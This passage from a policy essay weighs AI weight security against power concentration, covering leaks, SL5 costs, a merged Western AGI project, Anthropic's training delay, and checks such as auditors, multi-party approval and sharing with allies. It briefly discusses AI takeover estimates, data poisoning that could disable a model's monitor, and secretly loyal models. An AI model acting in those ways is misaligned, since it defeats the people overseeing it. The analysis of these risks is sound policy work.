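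The incident is good evidence that safeguards can hinder legitimate work. It does much less to support the case for theft or leakage, because the model that helped had been published on purpose. Unlike a criminal, a company with customers and lawyers would also hesitate to run stolen weights. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a suitable model ready on their own computers before an attack, and said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

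Whether wider access helps defenders more than attackers also depends on what limits each side. AI helps software companies find and fix flaws. In Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026), the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, says that the Linux project alone fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. But many organisations are slow to install the fixes.

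Suppose attackers need 30 days to exploit a newly discovered flaw and an organisation needs 40 days to fix it, so the organisation is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the organisation's to 20, both are faster, but the organisation is now exposed for 19 days. It would be safer only if AI cut more days from fixing the flaw than from exploiting it.

Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects attackers to gain more from AI than defenders for now, according to Martin. Attackers can use an AI agent as soon as it works fairly often, because they lose little when an attempt fails. Defenders have to be sure that an agent will not shut down a hospital's computers by mistake, and Chismon does not think autonomous defences are mature enough yet. Zhang also notes that AI's unreliability keeps defenders from using it in the systems that attackers most want to reach.

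Some security firms also lack the staff to deal with the rise in attacks, according to Kobie (2026) in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*, though not all firms agree there is a shortage. A leaked model might help an overworked security team analyse attacks, but it would do little for an organisation that has not installed available security updates.

The argument that defenders would have the model too is weaker still for biological weapons. Even the best model would not let defenders vaccinate a country overnight, because defence against a new virus needs factories, trials and public cooperation. Until countries have built those defences, giving both sides the same model probably helps attackers more.

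### Whether a leak only brings harm forward

If open models will match a leaked model within months, the leak only lets criminals start sooner. This is a strong argument that the leak does little harm when the leaked model is close to the best open one, as LLaMA and Miqu were. But an earlier start may still add harm. If a leak gave amateurs significant help with biological weapons six months before any open model did, the estimate of 100,000 deaths a year would imply about 50,000 extra deaths on average. The extra harm would be smaller if the same few attackers acted earlier and then stopped.

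A leak would also deprive defenders of time to prepare. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites the AI Security Institute's estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. During that time, companies can use the best closed models to find and fix their own security flaws before attackers have anything as good. Security researchers quoted in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) thought this might still give defenders an advantage. If a closed model leaked as soon as its developer finished it, attackers could start using it as early as defenders could.

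The reply fails if the leaked model is far ahead of the open ones, which is most likely when its developer has never released it. It also fails if no open model ever catches up. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* guesses that large companies and governments will probably not want to publish models that can greatly speed up AI research or survive and copy themselves without human help. If they stop publishing at that point, a leak of such a model would expose the public to a danger it would not otherwise have faced for years, if at all.

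### Safety research and public awareness

Wide access can also reduce other risks. Researchers outside the companies can retrain an open model, experiment with removing its refusals and examine its internal workings, which a closed service rarely allows. People who can see what AI does may also take its dangers more seriously. For these reasons, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* concludes that publishing models able to help amateurs with biological weapons would probably do more good than harm, despite the deaths it would be likely to cause. It does not recommend campaigning for such releases, because those deaths are likely while the benefits are uncertain.

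The conclusion depends on how large the other risks are. The essay puts the chance that AI systems take over at about 30%, and the expected death toll from AI at about 20% of humanity. A hundred thousand deaths a year would be about one in 80,000 people, so publishing the models would make up for a year of deaths if it reduced the expected toll from 20% to 19.999%. Nobody could measure an effect that small. Nor could anyone be sure that it was a benefit, since outside researchers might use the same weights to make AI more capable, which the essay counts as a probable harm.

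One reader objects that safety researchers have hardly used the largest open models and mostly work with much smaller ones. If so, a leaked frontier model would add little to their research, though they may use large models more as the tools improve. Universities might also refuse to work with stolen weights. A private theft would not help outside researchers, and it would raise public awareness only if someone discovered it.

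The author would also stop supporting open access once a model could make progress in AI algorithms about 1.5 times as fast, because the danger of spreading it would then probably outweigh the benefit to safety research. A rival trying to keep up with the leader would most want to steal such a model. The case for open access is therefore weakest for the models whose theft could do most to prevent a monopoly.

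## How protecting weights shifts power, and deliberate ways to share it

Securing an AI model changes who holds power even if nobody ever tries to steal it. When a company adopts the strongest security, fewer of its employees can use its best model, outsiders learn less about what the model can do, and smaller competitors may not be able to afford the same protection. Most of these changes concentrate power further, and a fair case for better security has to account for them. But whoever protects a model can also choose who else may use or inspect it, and such arrangements might provide the restraint that Jordan expects from theft.

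### Fewer people see the strongest models

Guarding the weights file need not affect many people because, as Brundage pointed out, most researchers and customers only send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. But a thief could exploit the access of anyone who can use the model, so a company that fears theft has reason to limit use as well.

Companies already restrict access to frontier models for reasons other than theft. Anthropic kept Mythos from general users for four months, as Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility*. Amodei wrote in November that the company had also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The company was worried mainly about misuse and what the models might do without permission. Limits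 meant to stop theft would likewise reduce the number of people who know what a model can do.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, argued in 2025 that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical. If only a small group in a company and its government knew about the system, a few safety researchers would have to judge it without help or criticism from the many outside experts. That group would also control an extremely powerful technology while the public, and perhaps most of the legislature, did not know it existed.

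Kokotajlo's argument is about hiding the system, which is different from guarding the weights. A company can keep the weights in a sealed data centre and still tell everyone what the model can do. But the two kinds of secrecy tend to grow together, because a company that expects spies has an excuse to say less about everything. The Manhattan Project's security, for example, hid the bomb from Congress much better than from the Soviet Union.

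Outsiders also struggle to check what a company tells them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. Assessors have neither for a model that the company keeps internal. Developers who give assessors more than this can influence the timing and scope of the work and whether the results are published.

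### What strict security costs researchers

Security strong enough to stop a determined state would slow research, and it might slow safety research most. Researchers would have to wait for approval before running many experiments or installing a new tool. They could discuss ideas with fewer colleagues and would see fewer results from other teams. Limits on how much data can leave the network that holds the weights would also hamper interpretability research, the study of a model's internal workings, because data from those experiments might reveal too much about the weights.

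Much of today's safety research tests training methods and monitoring systems on the most capable model available. People without access to that model can't do this work, so a small cleared team is left to judge whether the model is safe. This is close to the situation Kokotajlo warns about, and it can arise even if everyone involved has good intentions.

A company that also wanted to stop sabotage would need even tighter rules. It can protect weights by limiting what leaves the network, but training requires bringing in large amounts of data. An attacker who corrupted some of that data might disable the system that monitors the model without stealing anything.

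### Who can afford it

Much of the cost of top-level security is the same for a small developer as for a large one. RAND's measures for SL5, for example, include strong limits on outside software, so a company might have to write its own versions of tools that it now gets free. It would need many more engineers, each of whom could be a spy. The new tools might also contain more undiscovered flaws, because far fewer people would have used them.

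Suppose this protection costs $1 billion a year, an invented figure. It would add about 2.5% to Anthropic's yearly spending on compute and infrastructure, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. It would double the costs of a developer that spends $1 billion a year in total. If a government required SL5 of everyone who trains frontier models, the smaller developer would probably have to stop training them, and nobody could publish their weights.

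Public money could reduce this effect, depending on who receives it. *AI Security Priorities* calls for public investment in measures that companies cannot justify commercially. A tamper-proof module that any developer could buy would help small companies most, whereas a subsidy for the leader's data centres would widen its advantage. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, which could profit from its recommendations.

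### Why governments gain a reason to take over

*AI Security Priorities* argues that no company can deal alone with the attacks it faces from states. It therefore recommends that governments share classified intelligence with developers and help vet the people who handle sensitive AI capabilities. Both measures would probably improve security. They would also give officials more influence, because whoever grants a clearance can decide who works on the strongest models.

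If a government still considered the companies' security too weak, it might go further and merge them into one project, or choose one as its partner and stop the others from advancing. The obvious partner would be the company with the best security. Either move would be meant to guard against theft, but could create the kind of monopoly that theft is supposed to prevent.

### One Western project or several

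In a 2024 research note, Forethought considers what would happen if the West, here mostly meaning the United States, merged its AGI projects into one.

Merging AI companies into a single project could help or hurt security. The project would have fewer systems to defend, more money and closer help from the government. But it would also be a more tempting target, and foreign states might attack it earlier, before its defences were ready. If it grew large enough, it could have more employees and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. Forethought thinks merging would probably make the weights harder to steal but also make rivals try harder, so the overall effect is unclear. It expects the merger to protect the weights better against weaker thieves than against China, which would have both the skill and a stronger motive to steal them.

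A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project can race too and regulation could slow companies that stay separate. Racing with China could increase or decrease. If the United States pooled its chips, it might gain a longer lead, which could allow it to pause later. But China might pool its own chips in response, bureaucracy might slow the American project, and a project founded to beat China would be politically hard to stop.

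Forethought is most confident about the effect on power. A single project would have no Western rival to expose its misconduct. It would not need to sell its best systems to keep its customers, so the rest of the world would get less use of them. It would also be closer to the government, since there is only one president to supervise it. Officials could write rules to limit these effects, but Forethought says these would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon. It concludes that centralising is probably bad on balance because it concentrates power, but stresses that this is very uncertain.

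Critics reply that several projects are only as secure as the weakest. Suppose five projects have similar models and each has a 10% chance of losing its weights each year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses them in a given year is 41%. Even if a single project attracted enough extra attacks to triple its risk to 30%, the technology would still be less likely to leak. This argument is weaker if the least secure project is well behind the leader, because a thief would get only an older model.

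Some critics also object to comparing the two arrangements at the same date rather than at the same level of capability. If a merged project reached dangerous capabilities sooner, it would have less time to prepare its defences. Others expect centralisation to slow progress, which would give a merged project more time.

The disagreement also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought's researchers put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher has more reason to want few AI projects, since each additional one could cause a catastrophe. They also have less reason to worry about which people would control AI, because they think humans may well lose control of it.

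### What Anthropic's delay cost

Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run shows how much of its lead a company may give up for better protection. In the paragraph that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese models.

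The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimates that the real delay is far less. In the group's model, the postponement delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group suspects that this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The figures differ so much because Anthropic has postponed one training run but not the rest of its research. Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before using each new model for capabilities research, which would have more effect. If the company kept this up while AI took over its research, the group expects the wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

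The estimate suggests that a leading company can take time to improve its security without losing much ground, at least if the delay is short. It is weaker evidence about how much ground a company would lose by reaching SL5, which could take years. The six weeks also include alignment work, so protecting the weights accounts for only part of the delay.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could know the pause was real. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a generation of models and planned to spend those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another commenter answered that an employee would expose a fake pause. That is plausible while many employees can see what the company is doing, but less plausible as security rules limit how many can.

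### Sharing access on purpose

People who fear both theft and monopoly can look for ways to share some power over a model without letting a thief choose who gets it. The table compares five such ways.

| Measure | Concentration it mainly checks | Who could revoke it | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for auditors and rival branches of government | A faction over its own people | The developer, or the legislature if a law requires it | The company deceives them, or nobody acts on their findings |
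| Approval by several parties | A faction over its own people | Whoever appoints the approvers | All the approvers answer to one person |
| Sharing with allied states | One state over others | The leader's government, except for copies already delivered | Allies leak the model or depend on the leader for chips |
| Published capability reports | All three kinds, weakly | The developer or its government | The reports are false or leave out the best model |
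| Delayed release of weaker models | A company over its market | The developer, for future models only | The models are too weak to matter, or dangerous to publish |

### Auditors and legislators

In its report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought proposes giving different groups access to different dangerous capabilities. Auditors and many employees should be able to use models that do AI research, so that nobody can plant a hidden loyalty that others cannot detect. Representatives of all political parties, and even foreign governments, should have access to strategic advice from AI. Few people should have access to military capabilities, but several government bodies should oversee their use.

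Including the opposition matters because a president who controls the executive branch might also control any auditor inside it. Legislators from a rival party have their own reasons to look for misconduct.

Auditing is not yet good enough to catch a determined liar. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. The next, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, relies less on what a company says about itself. The top two are not yet feasible, including the highest, at which auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Executives who planned to seize power would try to deceive their auditors, so audits would be least reliable when a country most needed them. Auditors who depend on the company for their fees may also hesitate to investigate thoroughly.

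Some companies have begun to allow more scrutiny. Anthropic has given staff from the evaluation groups METR and SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture what it calls "employee-like access". In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, so for now a company could stop complying, but the White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

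Amodei wants a law that would require embedded evaluators at every frontier company and let the government block both releases and internal training. Lifland expects many disputed decisions but supports the law because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own. Such a law would be harder for a company to escape, but officials could misuse their new power to favour an obedient company.

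### Several people with a key

A developer can require several people to agree before anyone moves the weights or uses a version of the model without safeguards. This is one of the few measures that make both theft and the abuse of power harder. Most security aims to stop outsiders and junior employees. Forethought argues that security must also stop the most senior executives, who have the best chance of removing a model's restrictions or training it to be secretly loyal to them.

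Suppose three people must approve a request, and each has a 20% chance of agreeing to an illegal one. If they decide independently, all three agree only 0.8% of the time. But if the chief executive can replace anyone who refuses, the executive will eventually find three who agree. The approvers therefore need to come from different institutions, such as the company's safety team, an outside auditor and a court.

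Retraining is another weak point, because technical staff often retrain models for ordinary research, and any of these runs could produce a version that ignores the original restrictions. Approval would have to cover training as well as access, which would slow the company down and give it a reason to drop the rule. Forethought also suggests a less burdensome precaution. After training, the developer computes a digital fingerprint of the weights and stores it in several safe places, so that others can check later whether anyone has tampered with the weights.

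### Allied states

States can also agree to share control. Forethought's example is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic bombs against each other, and not to use them against anyone else without each other's consent.

But in 1946 Congress, most of whose members did not know about the agreement, passed a law that stopped the United States from sharing atomic secrets with other countries. Britain lost its access and did not test its own bomb until 1952. Sharing had also created openings for spies such as Klaus Fuchs, who came to Los Alamos with the British team. Sharing an AI model with an ally likewise gives thieves another place to steal it from.

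How much power an ally gains depends on whether it gets a copy of the weights. If it can only send questions to a model in an American data centre, the United States can cut it off almost immediately. A copy in the ally's own data centre would keep working, although the ally would still need a supply of chips and would get no later models without American consent. Allies with working copies could resist American pressure and might refuse to support a takeover inside the United States. Sharing weights with allies would do little to reassure China, which might see only a stronger coalition.

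### Published reports

Publicly reporting what a company's models can do is inexpensive and gives no one a dangerous capability. Forethought wants these reports to include models used only internally, since those could help a small group build the next generation in secret. It also wants companies to disclose who uses their systems and with how much compute.

Compute may be the easiest of these to verify. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly publish how they divide their chips among uses such as serving customers, safety research and making models more capable, and that an independent auditor check the figures. Outsiders could then see a sudden shift of chips to an unexplained internal project.

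Reports give people a reason to act but no means to do so, so they work best alongside courts and legislatures that still have power. Reports may also help competitors, as the Smyth Report helped Soviet engineers, and news of a large advance could make a rival government hurry.

### Weaker models, later

A leading developer could publish or sell models that are less capable than its best one. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Effective compute takes into account better training methods as well as more chips. Forethought also suggests cheap access to models near the frontier, so that the leader cannot hoard them or charge monopoly prices.

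A release rule based on compute would limit the gap between released models and the leader's better than a fixed delay if progress became very fast. If the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year, releasing models after a year is the same as releasing them when they have a tenth of the leader's effective compute. If AI research speeds up until effective compute grows a thousandfold a year, a model released after a year has only a thousandth of the leader's. The compute rule would still release it at a tenth, after about four months.

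Selling the weights to a few developers would add less to the risk of misuse than publishing them, because fewer people would have them. But once the frontier has moved far enough, even a weaker model could help someone make biological weapons, and the leading developer could then cite safety as a reason to stop releasing models.

### What a leader can take back

A leader can dismiss its auditors, ignore an accord or cut off an ally, but it cannot undo the theft of its weights. Defenders of insecurity can add that theft doesn't need the leader's consent, so it could restrain even a leader that refuses every other check. Forethought itself says it has seen no convincing plan to stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks and balances once it has enormous power.

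The objection is right about a single stolen copy but less so about weak security as a policy. Because copies age quickly, theft remains a check only if thieves keep succeeding. A leader can stop them by fixing its security flaws, and nobody would object. By contrast, dismissing auditors or defying a court at least warns others that something is wrong while they may still be able to respond.

Some deliberate checks are also hard to cancel. A company cannot repeal a law, and a legislature does not need the president's permission to conduct oversight. If a developer has built technical limits into the systems it supplies to a government, officials cannot remove them on their own. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many other protections, but expects this to be harder when the protections impose little burden and people understand the reasons for them. It also thinks that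 some leaders would never consider seizing power unless they saw an easy opportunity.

Sharing weights on purpose is as irreversible as having them stolen. A government that wants a check its successors cannot cancel can give copies, along with the chips to run them, to several allies with working courts and good security. The hard part is getting the leader in the AI race to agree. That will probably be easiest before anyone knows who the leader will be, because a company that might lose has reason to support limits on the winner.

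This kind of bargain is hardest between hostile states. The United States is very unlikely to give China its best weights, and China would have trouble verifying that a promised model was the best one. A state in China's position that steals the weights gets something no one would offer it. The nearest peaceful alternatives are guarantees of sovereignty and a share of the benefits, but a leading state with a decisive advantage could go back on both.
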